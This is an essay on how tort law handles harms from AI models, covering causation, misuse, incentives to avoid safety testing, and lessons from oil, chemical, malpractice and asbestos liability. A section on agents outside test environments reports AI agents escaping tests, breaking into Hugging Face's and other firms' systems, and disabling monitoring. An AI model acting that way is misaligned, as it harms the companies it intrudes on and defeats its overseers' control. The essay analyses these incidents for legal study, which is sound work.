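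Victims who do know that AI was involved may face several companies that blame one another. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is not settled whether the American developer is also liable. The answer matters most when the local company is small. In California, a claimant can collect all their medical bills and lost earnings from any one of the companies responsible. But each company pays only its own share of the award for pain and suffering, so the claimant loses whatever share an insolvent company owed.

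National borders are another obstacle. A New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a metal-cutting machine made in England, and the Supreme Court held in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) that he could not sue the manufacturer in New Jersey because it had not directed its business at that state. A Chinese developer that posts model weights for anyone to download could make a similar argument. Victims can sue where the developer is based, but few will do so over a modest injury. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, but never did, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal.

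Some harm is spread so thinly that nobody has a reason to sue. If a faulty shopping agent costs each of 10 million people 20 dollars, the total loss is 200 million dollars, but no lawyer will take a 20-dollar case. A class action can combine the claims, but companies often prevent this by making users agree to individual arbitration. The Supreme Court allowed this in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about 30 dollars of sales tax. Injured people who have no contract with the company have made no such agreement, but their circumstances may differ so much that a judge refuses to treat them as a class.

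### Crimes that someone else commits

When a criminal misuses a model, the developer will argue that the criminal's act was an intervening cause, which is an event that happens after the defendant's carelessness and contributes to the injury. If a court decides that the event should relieve the defendant of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause.

The decision usually depends on foreseeability, and many courts ask whether the injury came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots a visitor, but not if the child drops it on the visitor's foot. A developer that removes a model's safeguards against writing malicious software is careless because criminals might use the model to attack computers. If one does, the damage falls within that risk. If another user loses money on the model's investment advice, the loss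 falls outside it, because the safeguards were not there to prevent bad investment advice.

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the details of the harm, so lawyers argue about how broadly to describe it. A developer could surely foresee that somebody would use its model in a cyberattack, but it will say that nobody could have foreseen a teenager shutting down a particular hospital's pharmacy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to a stricter approach in the nuclear industry, where operators with inadequate security stay liable for harm that other people cause. They want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse.

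Even when misuse was foreseeable, a claimant must still prove that the model made a difference. Suppose ten hospitals a year suffer a certain kind of attack, and a careless release raises the number to 16. The release caused six attacks, but nobody can tell which six. For each hospital, the probability that the release caused its attack is 6 in 16, or 37.5 percent. A claimant needs more than 50 percent, so all 16 claims fail. If the number had risen to 25, the probability would be 60 percent, and every hospital could win, including the ten that criminals would have attacked anyway.

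### Proving that carelessness made the difference

A negligence claimant must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer skipped a safety test, the claimant must show that the test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil argues that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace how a model came to behave as it did, and considers this difficulty a reason for strict liability.

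Ramakrishnan replies that courts can decide such cases without looking inside the model. In cases about car design, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about what to release, and accident rates. In cases about human error, they don't need an account of what happened in anyone's brain. Courts have also lowered the standard of proof when the usual one would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard and his captain did not turn back to search. The crew had last seen him more than five hours before they noticed he was missing, so nobody could show that a search would have saved him. An appeals court still made the shipowner pay full damages.

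Judge Guido Calabresi stated a general version of this rule in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose. If conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan concludes that claimants with strong evidence of carelessness can expect some leeway on causation. This answers much of Weil's objection when the claimant knows which model was involved. If a jury hears that a developer ignored its own staff's warnings, it probably won't require proof of exactly what another month of testing would have found.

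It helps less when nobody knows which model the criminal used. The closest precedent is the litigation over DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters usually could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. The companies' pills were interchangeable, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each had created. It would be a less fair measure for AI, because models differ greatly in what they can do and how well their safeguards work, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales to count.

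Because of these difficulties, a developer may expect to pay less in damages if it chooses the more dangerous kind of release. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep records that later show who did what. It has no such records once people run the weights on their own machines. Suppose a model would cause 10 million dollars of expected harm if the developer kept control of it and 30 million if it published the weights. If victims could prove their case 80 percent of the time with the records and 10 percent without them, the developer would expect to pay 8 million dollars for the safer release and 3 million for the more dangerous one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability reduces this temptation, because a jury can treat the decision to publish as careless. Strict liability would not count the decision itself against the developer. Even under negligence,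 though, a jury will hear the case only if the victim has some evidence of which model was involved.

### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models then turned out to have entered three organizations' systems during testing, and that Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) says nobody was quite sure who is liable in such cases, and Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the question open. Parts of the question are open, but ordinary negligence law answers much of it.

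Hugging Face is the obvious victim, along with any customers whose confidential data the agents obtained. Its main losses would be the cost of finding out what the agents had done, securing its servers and informing customers. A negligence claim is weakest for losses like these, because the duty of care is narrow for purely financial loss. Hugging Face would need to show that the agents damaged its property, perhaps by altering or disabling its systems. Another tort, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's belongings, but it has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected such a claim over thousands of unwanted emails because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.

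California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a system recover what it reasonably spent checking whether an intruder had altered anything. But the intruder must have acted "knowingly", and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it will be hard to attribute an AI agent's intentions to the company that built it. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises the same difficulty and also bars private suits under the Act for negligent software design.

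A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the claimant must still prove every other element of the claim, including knowledge where a statute requires it.

Evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger would help a claimant under both the statute and negligence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a complaint alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards, took a compromised system offline on 5 July after agents had misused it, and resumed testing two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If the allegations are accurate, a jury could easily find that OpenAI should have foreseen another escape.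 Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. Under tort law, the owner of an escaped tiger is strictly liable even if the cage was locked. A claimant could ask a court to apply strict liability to testing AI agents for hacking ability, on the grounds that it is similarly dangerous, though no court has yet done so.

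Product liability probably would not apply, because OpenAI was using the models itself and Hugging Face had not bought or received a defective product. In a letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general (2026) cited reports that the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. Even if OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, the copies that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal experiment.

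Some of the other incidents also involve a contractor. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reports that Irregular, which builds practice networks for testing models, accidentally connected some of those networks to the real internet. Its clients included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, with exceptions for inherently dangerous work. A victim would therefore do best to sue both Irregular and its client, and could expect each to say that the other should have checked the connection.

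### Who has sued

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by late September 2026. It may not want to, because its business depends on AI developers, including OpenAI, publishing models on its site. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. The suit's central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

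LASST was not the victim of the break-in, so it had to claim a loss of its own, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the incident when they would otherwise have worked on other projects. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). But the law does not provide damages, so even a complete victory would not make OpenAI pay for what happened to Hugging Face. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST wants a court order against further unauthorized access and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

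State officials do not need an injury of their own. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led fifteen states in an August letter asking OpenAI to stop the tests until it could run them safely. California went further and sued in November. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also wants civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law caps these at 2,500 dollars per violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to at most 200,000 dollars. They could be far larger if it counted each person OpenAI misled, so the total depends mostly on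 how the judge decides to count violations.

### Reasons not to look

Both lawsuits rely heavily on information that OpenAI published. LASST's complaint draws on the company's technical report and on one by the independent evaluator METR, both released on 26 August. According to Boone, California also cites OpenAI's disclosure that some of its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing such reports is dangerous.

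Liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers in their own products, which Ramakrishnan considers one of the most serious drawbacks of relying on it. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the product can cause the harm, which helps claimants prove causation. They also show that the company knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. The company may therefore prefer not to run the test, or not to write down or disclose what it finds. Chemical and car makers face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI, and society depends on developers to discover dangers that outsiders cannot find. For these reasons, Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

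Suppose a model may have a flaw that would cause 100 million dollars of harm and cost 60 million to fix, and the developer can check for it at no cost. If the developer never checks, injured people will win one time in four, so it expects the flaw to cost it 25 million. If it checks, finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, its own records will raise the victims' chance of winning to 90 percent and lead the court to double the award, for an expected cost of 180 million. A developer that knows about the flaw would therefore pay 60 million to fix it, but it does better by not checking and expecting to pay 25 million. Whenever the flaw exists, society loses 40 million dollars, the harm minus the cost of the fix. If the fix cost less than 25 million, the developer would be willing to check. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest for flaws that are expensive to fix, as deep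 problems in a model's behavior often are.

The problem remains under strict liability. The claimant would no longer have to prove carelessness, but the developer's records would still help prove causation, and evidence of recklessness would still increase the award.

There is good evidence of similar behavior in cybersecurity. When a company suffers a data breach, it often hires investigators through its lawyers, hoping to keep the findings confidential. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in interviews that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to write a report, which made it harder for the company's own staff to learn from the breach.

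Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that thorough documentation protects responsible developers by showing a court that they took care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce an operator's liability. This is plausible for a company whose records show that it found problems and fixed them, but it offers little reassurance to a company that expects to find a problem it cannot afford to fix.

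OpenAI's conduct fits neither view perfectly. It published detailed reports about the Hugging Face incident, although it must have known that claimants would read them. A company that wants to keep its customers' trust may have to explain a break-in that the victim already knows about, but it has less reason to disclose incidents that nobody else has noticed. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively with the attorney general.

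### What lawsuits uncover

Lawsuits can also force information out of companies. Jacob and Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence is especially good at this because the claimant has to show what the defendant did wrong. Lawyers demand internal messages, question engineers under oath and ask experts what a careful company would have done. Journalists and regulators can then use what the lawyers find. Under strict liability, the claimant has less need to seek this evidence. Ramakrishnan cites Reynolds (2016), a study of car recalls, which found that investigations by private lawyers had helped to start some of them.

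The complaints against OpenAI, which allege that it squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week, look like an example. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes a related allegation that the company released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The accusations also put pressure on OpenAI to defend its testing publicly. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

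But claimants made these allegations when they filed suit, before OpenAI had to hand over any documents. *The Washington Post*, citing employees, had reported the one-week testing period in July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. So far, the lawsuits have done more to spread and clarify this information than to uncover it. Jacob and Shapira's argument will get a better test if OpenAI's internal records reach a public courtroom. That has been slow to happen, and the parties may settle first or a judge may order them to keep documents confidential.

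The better lawsuits become at exposing internal documents, the more reason a company has not to write them. For common injuries, exposing documents may still be worth that drawback, since those from one case can prevent hundreds of similar injuries. In a catastrophe, the documents would come out only after the harm, but the company's reluctance to investigate would have begun years earlier.

### Letting a malfunction prove carelessness

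Ramakrishnan proposes to make negligence easier to prove through a malfunction doctrine. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or plainly falls short of what people can expect of a safe system, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The doctrine resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. An English court let him recover without showing who had been careless, because such accidents do not normally happen unless someone is careless. Product liability already has a similar rule for products that fail in ways a sound product would not.

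In the milder version, the jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction but does not have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care. Either would make more claims worth bringing. Suppose a family has a 60 percent chance of winning 300,000 dollars, but would have to spend 250,000 on experts and lawyers to show what was wrong with the developer's training methods. Its expected award is 180,000 dollars, so it won't sue. If the malfunction alone were enough to support the claim, and the case cost 50,000 dollars, the family would sue.

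Hugging Face would benefit too, because an agent that breaks into another company's servers does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Hugging Face could therefore get a claim of carelessness to a jury without reconstructing how OpenAI designed its tests. It would still have to show a kind of loss that negligence law recognizes, which is why Ramakrishnan also wants courts to widen the developer's duty of care. OpenAI has called its agents' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented", but Ramakrishnan doubts this would work as a defense. A developer that releases a dangerous model and says it could not predict or prevent the danger may expose itself to punitive damages.

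If claimants no longer have to investigate a developer's conduct, however, they may uncover less about it. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, partly because it would be unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. Claimants will also keep looking for evidence of recklessness, since it can bring them punitive damages. The doctrine is less helpful to victims of misuse, because a model that helps a criminal write malicious software may be working as its user intended. The doctrine also can't help a victim who doesn't know which model caused the harm.

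It also gives a developer no reason to look for flaws before an accident. Courts could in principle add a penalty for failing to investigate. In the earlier example, the penalty would have to raise the expected cost of ignorance from 25 million dollars to at least 60 million. Because victims win only one case in four, the court would need to add at least 140 million dollars to the 100-million-dollar award. It would also need to know which tests the developer should have run. It could fairly penalize a developer for skipping a test that its competitors were running, but it would struggle to do so for a danger nobody had thought to test for. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem, and wants officials or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly.

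## What other hazardous industries show

The arguments so far have relied mostly on models and invented figures. Oil drillers, chemical plants and hospitals have faced liability for decades, and economists have measured how they responded when the law changed. The most convincing studies use a change that affected only some companies, because the others show roughly what would have happened without the change.

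### Leaving the danger to small companies

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia, and pesticide dust covered the floor of the Life Sciences plant. As Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million when the company was worth $32, so it never paid. Allied paid millions of dollars in fines for its discharges.

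In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied how common such arrangements were, using regressions on where small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980. In the early 1970s, changes in the law made companies more exposed to claims over diseases that appear long after workers breathe or touch a dangerous substance. A company that expects such claims has years to move the dangerous work elsewhere. Ringleb and Wiggins link the legal changes to substantial shifts in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Later papers usually cite their estimate as an increase of about 20 percent in the number of small corporations. Other causes are possible, since Congress also created a federal workplace safety agency in 1970, and small companies may have found its inspectors easier to avoid.

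Alberini and Austin tested strict liability more directly. The number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, and they compared the chemical spills that each state reported in those years. Their earlier work had found more spills in states with strict liability, but that simple comparison was misleading because states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Once they modeled that choice, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. This is weaker evidence than a sudden court ruling would provide, because it depends on how well the model explains legislatures' decisions.

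They also found signs that risky work had moved to smaller firms. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* suggests that small firms specialized in riskier processes but did not necessarily become more numerous, a milder effect than the one Ringleb and Wiggins described.

Oil companies still pass on their liabilities in a similar way. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. In NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells change operators each year, and the less valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, wells that no longer produce are 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than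 wells that stayed with the same operator. Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small operator with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer, but that does not explain why idle wells stay unplugged. States require financial guarantees from operators, but the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports that the sums are often too low to make plugging worthwhile.

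### When a parent company no longer has to pay

The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling protected parent companies from paying for pollution by subsidiaries they merely controlled. The case concerned Superfund, a 1980 law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while courts elsewhere already used a much narrower test. The ruling therefore came close to being an experiment, because it changed the law for about half the country's industrial plants and left it nearly unchanged for the rest.

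Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. After the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants compared with the others, and about 17 percent where the parent's shares traded publicly. Waste-reducing changes to production processes became 15 to 17 percent less common. Output and employment didn't measurably rise, so Akey and Appel attribute the extra pollution to reduced care. In the same regions, plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes a local cause unlikely. The percentages are rough, because nearly 85 percent of the plants' records for individual chemicals show no ground pollution.

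*Bestfoods* is useful evidence about catastrophic liability because it mattered mainly when a subsidiary could not pay for the cleanup. Parents and subsidiaries were still liable for ordinary accidents, and federal waste rules still applied. Yet companies changed their behavior, especially at financially weak subsidiaries. This supports the argument by defenders of liability that companies respond to distant and uncertain costs, but it also shows that they respond when those costs disappear. Superfund could not always make companies bear these costs anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed 4.8 billion dollars from Lyondell Chemical and 3.6 billion from Asarco, but both companies filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered a fraction of those amounts.

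A 2008 ruling in a case about Apex Oil had the opposite effect by making some cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, so lenders stood to lose more if a company polluted. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged more and that pollution fell among companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question. Lenders can evidently restrain a company when the law puts their money at risk.

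Companies can also respond to liability by buying other businesses. *Growing Out of Trouble* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) found that when scientists identified new carcinogens to which a company's workers had been exposed, the company tended to buy large, unrelated businesses with relatively high cash flows. These purchases made bankruptcy less likely but did nothing for the workers. An AI developer worried about lawsuits could likewise buy a profitable software company without making its models any safer.

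A company can also weigh the risk of liability carefully and decide to accept it. For decades, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost the company about a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales (2017) studied DuPont's internal documents, which suggest that its managers understood the danger and that continuing to pollute was profitable, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught.

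### Making sure somebody can pay

The best evidence on the judgment-proof problem comes from Texas. In 2001 the state legislature required every oil and gas operator to post a bond, a guarantee from a bank or insurer that it will pay up to a fixed sum if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. An operator with up to ten wells needed a bond of only $25,000, but the smallest fifth of operators each took in less than $27,000 a year, and a cautious insurer might charge them a lot for a bond or refuse to issue one.

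The state introduced the rule between March 2002 and February 2003, as each operator's annual license came up for renewal. Regulators had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare operators that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them. In the year the rule took effect, the share of operators leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Of the smallest fifth of operators, 28 percent left, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth, where the rule had no visible effect.

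Operators that left after the change abandoned about 0.025 wells for each lease they had operated, down from 0.08. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers accounted for the improvement, partly because those with the worst environmental records quit. The smallest 80 percent of operators cut their output by about 5 percent, so safety improved with relatively little loss of oil production.

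Well blowouts, which are sudden uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, are closer to a disaster. Boomhower finds that they fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The estimated fall is 51 percent when compared with Louisiana, which did not change its rules. This figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators and had to use state totals.

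The federal government required similar bonds for wells on public land but let them become far too small to cover cleanup. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) cites official figures that put the average bond in 2019 at $2,122 per well, about 3 percent of the $71,000 cost of restoring the site. The government later raised the minimum bonds but now proposes to return them to their levels from the 1950s and 1960s.

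Insurance can improve safety if its price depends on the risk. By 1990 federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that charged every owner the same small fee, regardless of the tank's condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. The other two states kept their funds.

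*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20 percent relative to the other states. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years, saving about 400 million dollars in cleanup costs.

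The private premiums gave owners a financial reason to choose safer tanks. One insurer charged 185 dollars a year for a new double-walled tank and 1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost roughly 3,000 dollars more to buy, but it saved more than 5,300 dollars in premiums over 30 years, measured in present value. Owners did not have to predict their own accidents, because insurers had already included that risk in the premiums.

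Tank owners were legally responsible for leaks under both systems, so the study measures how much risk-based pricing added to the effect of liability. Insurers could set such precise prices because they knew why tanks leak (usually rust) and had data on thousands of past leaks. Only one state switched systems, and some owners may have hidden leaks from a private insurer, although the penalty for failing to report one was $11,000 a day.

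### Doctors and malpractice

Doctors are sued far more often than oil companies, yet malpractice law appears to have little effect on the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies that compared places, periods or doctors with different exposure to lawsuits. Of the 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of avoidable hospital admissions and readmissions found a link. The evidence for deterrence was strongest in obstetrics, where seven studies found limited evidence of a link and nine found none.

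*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warns that grouping such different studies may have hidden real effects. Many of the studies examined small changes in state law, which doctors may not have noticed. A finding that slightly more liability makes no difference does not show that abolishing liability would be harmless. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found some evidence that care improved when states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it got worse when states limited damages. Doctors may therefore respond more to clear legal standards than to the size of awards.

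Insurance probably explains much of the weak effect. It usually pays the whole award, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. Injured patients also rarely sue. Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a claim. AI developers would face similarly weak incentives if they bought insurance at a price that didn't depend on how carefully they tested their models.

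### Three disasters

None of these studies covers a catastrophe. Bhopal, *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon show how courts treated rich companies after very large accidents, though three cases are too few for a statistical estimate.

| | Bhopal, 1984 | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | At least 5,295 deaths and more than 500,000 injuries | 11 million gallons of oil spilled off Alaska | 11 deaths and about 134 million gallons of oil spilled in the Gulf of Mexico |
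| Sum paid | 470 million dollars | About 4.4 billion dollars, including cleanup | About 65 billion dollars, including cleanup |
| Time to payment | Settlement after 4 years, with most awards to victims from the eighth year | Some payments in the first year, punitive damages after about 20 years | First claims within weeks, last installments due in the early 2030s |
| The company afterwards | Union Carbide shrank, and Dow bought it in 2001 | Exxon stayed highly profitable | BP sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and survived |

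The payments bear almost no relation to the number of people hurt. At Bhopal, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant. Union Carbide, an American company, owned 50.9 percent of the plant's operator. Victims sued in New York, but in 1986 a judge sent the cases to India at Union Carbide's request. The Indian government, which had taken over all the victims' claims, asked for about 3 billion dollars and settled for 470 million. That was a little over 800 dollars each, before interest, for the roughly 570,000 people who eventually received compensation.

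Union Carbide had annual sales of about 9.5 billion dollars and could have paid much more. At the American agencies' figure of more than 10 million dollars per death, the deaths alone would come to more than 53 billion. Even a tenth of that total would be eleven times the settlement. So the settlement was small mainly because of problems with jurisdiction and bargaining, and insolvency had little to do with it. India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement in 2023, although the settlement had assumed only about 3,000 deaths. People in a poorer country who are harmed by an American AI model could face the same obstacles.

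The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how long a rich defendant can keep a dispute going. Exxon began cleaning up and paying some claims within months, and settled with the federal and Alaskan governments in 1991. In 1994 a jury awarded fishermen and other residents $5 billion in punitive damages. Exxon appealed for 14 years, until the Supreme Court cut the award to $507.5 million. By then many of the roughly 32,000 claimants had died.

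The Court held that punitive damages in such maritime cases should normally be no larger than compensatory damages. Shavell proposes multiplying damages when some injurers escape suit, but under this limit punitive damages can at most double the total, which is enough only if at least half of all valid claims succeed. But the Court accepted that larger awards might be justified for misconduct that is hard to detect, which may include much AI misconduct.

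Deepwater Horizon is the best example of liability securing compensation. Within two months of an explosion that killed 11 workers at its well, BP had waived a legal cap of 75 million dollars on most damages and promised 20 billion dollars for a fund. The eventual cost was over a third of the company's value before the accident, which was roughly 180 billion dollars. BP could raise the money because its other oil fields kept producing. An AI developer whose main product had just caused a catastrophe might not have other income to draw on.

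However, liability failed as a deterrent here. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that many of the decisions that made the blowout more likely had saved BP and its contractors time and money. Running the rig cost around a million dollars a day, so with 65 billion dollars at stake, saving a day was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 65,000. BP had already paid well over a billion dollars in claims after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Its shareholders had good reason to want caution, but that incentive did not reach the people making decisions on the rig. Nobody can count the blowouts that fear of liability prevented at other wells, so one disaster does not show that the fear was useless.

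### Asbestos

Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibers. Executives at asbestos companies knew of the danger to workers' lungs by the 1930s. In 1935 the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The letter became public through litigation more than forty years later.

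Lawsuits became a serious threat to asbestos makers only in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the widow of an insulation worker in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. American use of asbestos peaked that year at about 800,000 tonnes and had fallen by more than 90 percent by 1990. Liability deserves only part of the credit, because federal agencies were also restricting asbestos. Even as use fell, people who had breathed the dust in the 1940s and 1950s continued to fall ill.

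Johns-Manville was a large, profitable company when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits, but it sought protection mainly from the many more it expected. The reorganization created a trust for victims, which began paying in 1988 but soon ran short of money. For much of its existence, the trust has paid new claimants 10 percent or less of the value it assigns to their injuries.

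Hiller describes how the company postponed and sometimes escaped liability, but rejects the view that its reorganization was a travesty of justice. A large surviving company could still earn money for people who would fall ill later. If the first claimants had divided up its assets, those people would have received nothing.

Dozens of other companies followed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had filed claims, that defendants and insurers had spent $70 billion, and that claimants had kept about 42 cents of each dollar. As the original producers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with weaker connections to asbestos, and some of those failed too. A company may therefore pay for harm that others mostly caused, long after the managers who chose to stay silent have retired.

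Some companies now separate old liabilities from their profitable businesses before claims come due. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) describes spinoffs that left environmental obligations with new companies that lacked the money to meet them. AI developers could do the same with liability for a harm that took decades to appear, such as gradual damage to children from AI companions.

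### How far the evidence applies to AI

The strongest results come from industries with many accidents. Texas had enough abandoned wells for Boomhower to see a change within months, and Yin and colleagues could count thousands of leaks. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a new liability rule cuts that chance by a fifth. The expected number of catastrophes in a decade would fall from 0.2 to 0.16. Most likely there would be none with or without the rule, so nobody could tell whether it had worked. Nuclear accidents are also rare, and Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957, so its record provides little evidence about full liability.

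Liability might reduce smaller, more frequent AI incidents, but it is unclear how much this would help prevent a catastrophe. Rust causes both small and large tank leaks, so a better tank prevents both. But a developer that stops its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may learn nothing about whether a more capable model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Causes and damage were also easier to establish in the older industries. Investigators raised the Deepwater Horizon well's failed blowout preventer from the seabed in 2010 and examined it, and there was no doubt whose well it was. Mesothelioma is an almost unmistakable sign of asbestos exposure. An AI model used in an attack may leave no such sign of its role, and an engineered pandemic would do damage in every country at once.

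Frontier developers also differ from these companies in ways that favor liability. They are few, rich and closely watched, while much of the evidence on evasion concerns small companies that regulators barely noticed. The Texas bonds drove out operators with a handful of wells but had little visible effect on the largest operators. By analogy, a bond or insurance requirement would matter most for the many small companies that adapt published model weights. BP is a better comparison for Anthropic or Google. Its wealth ensured that it paid, but did not prevent the disaster. BP also faced far less pressure to hurry than companies in the AI race do, because it did not expect its well to transform the economy.

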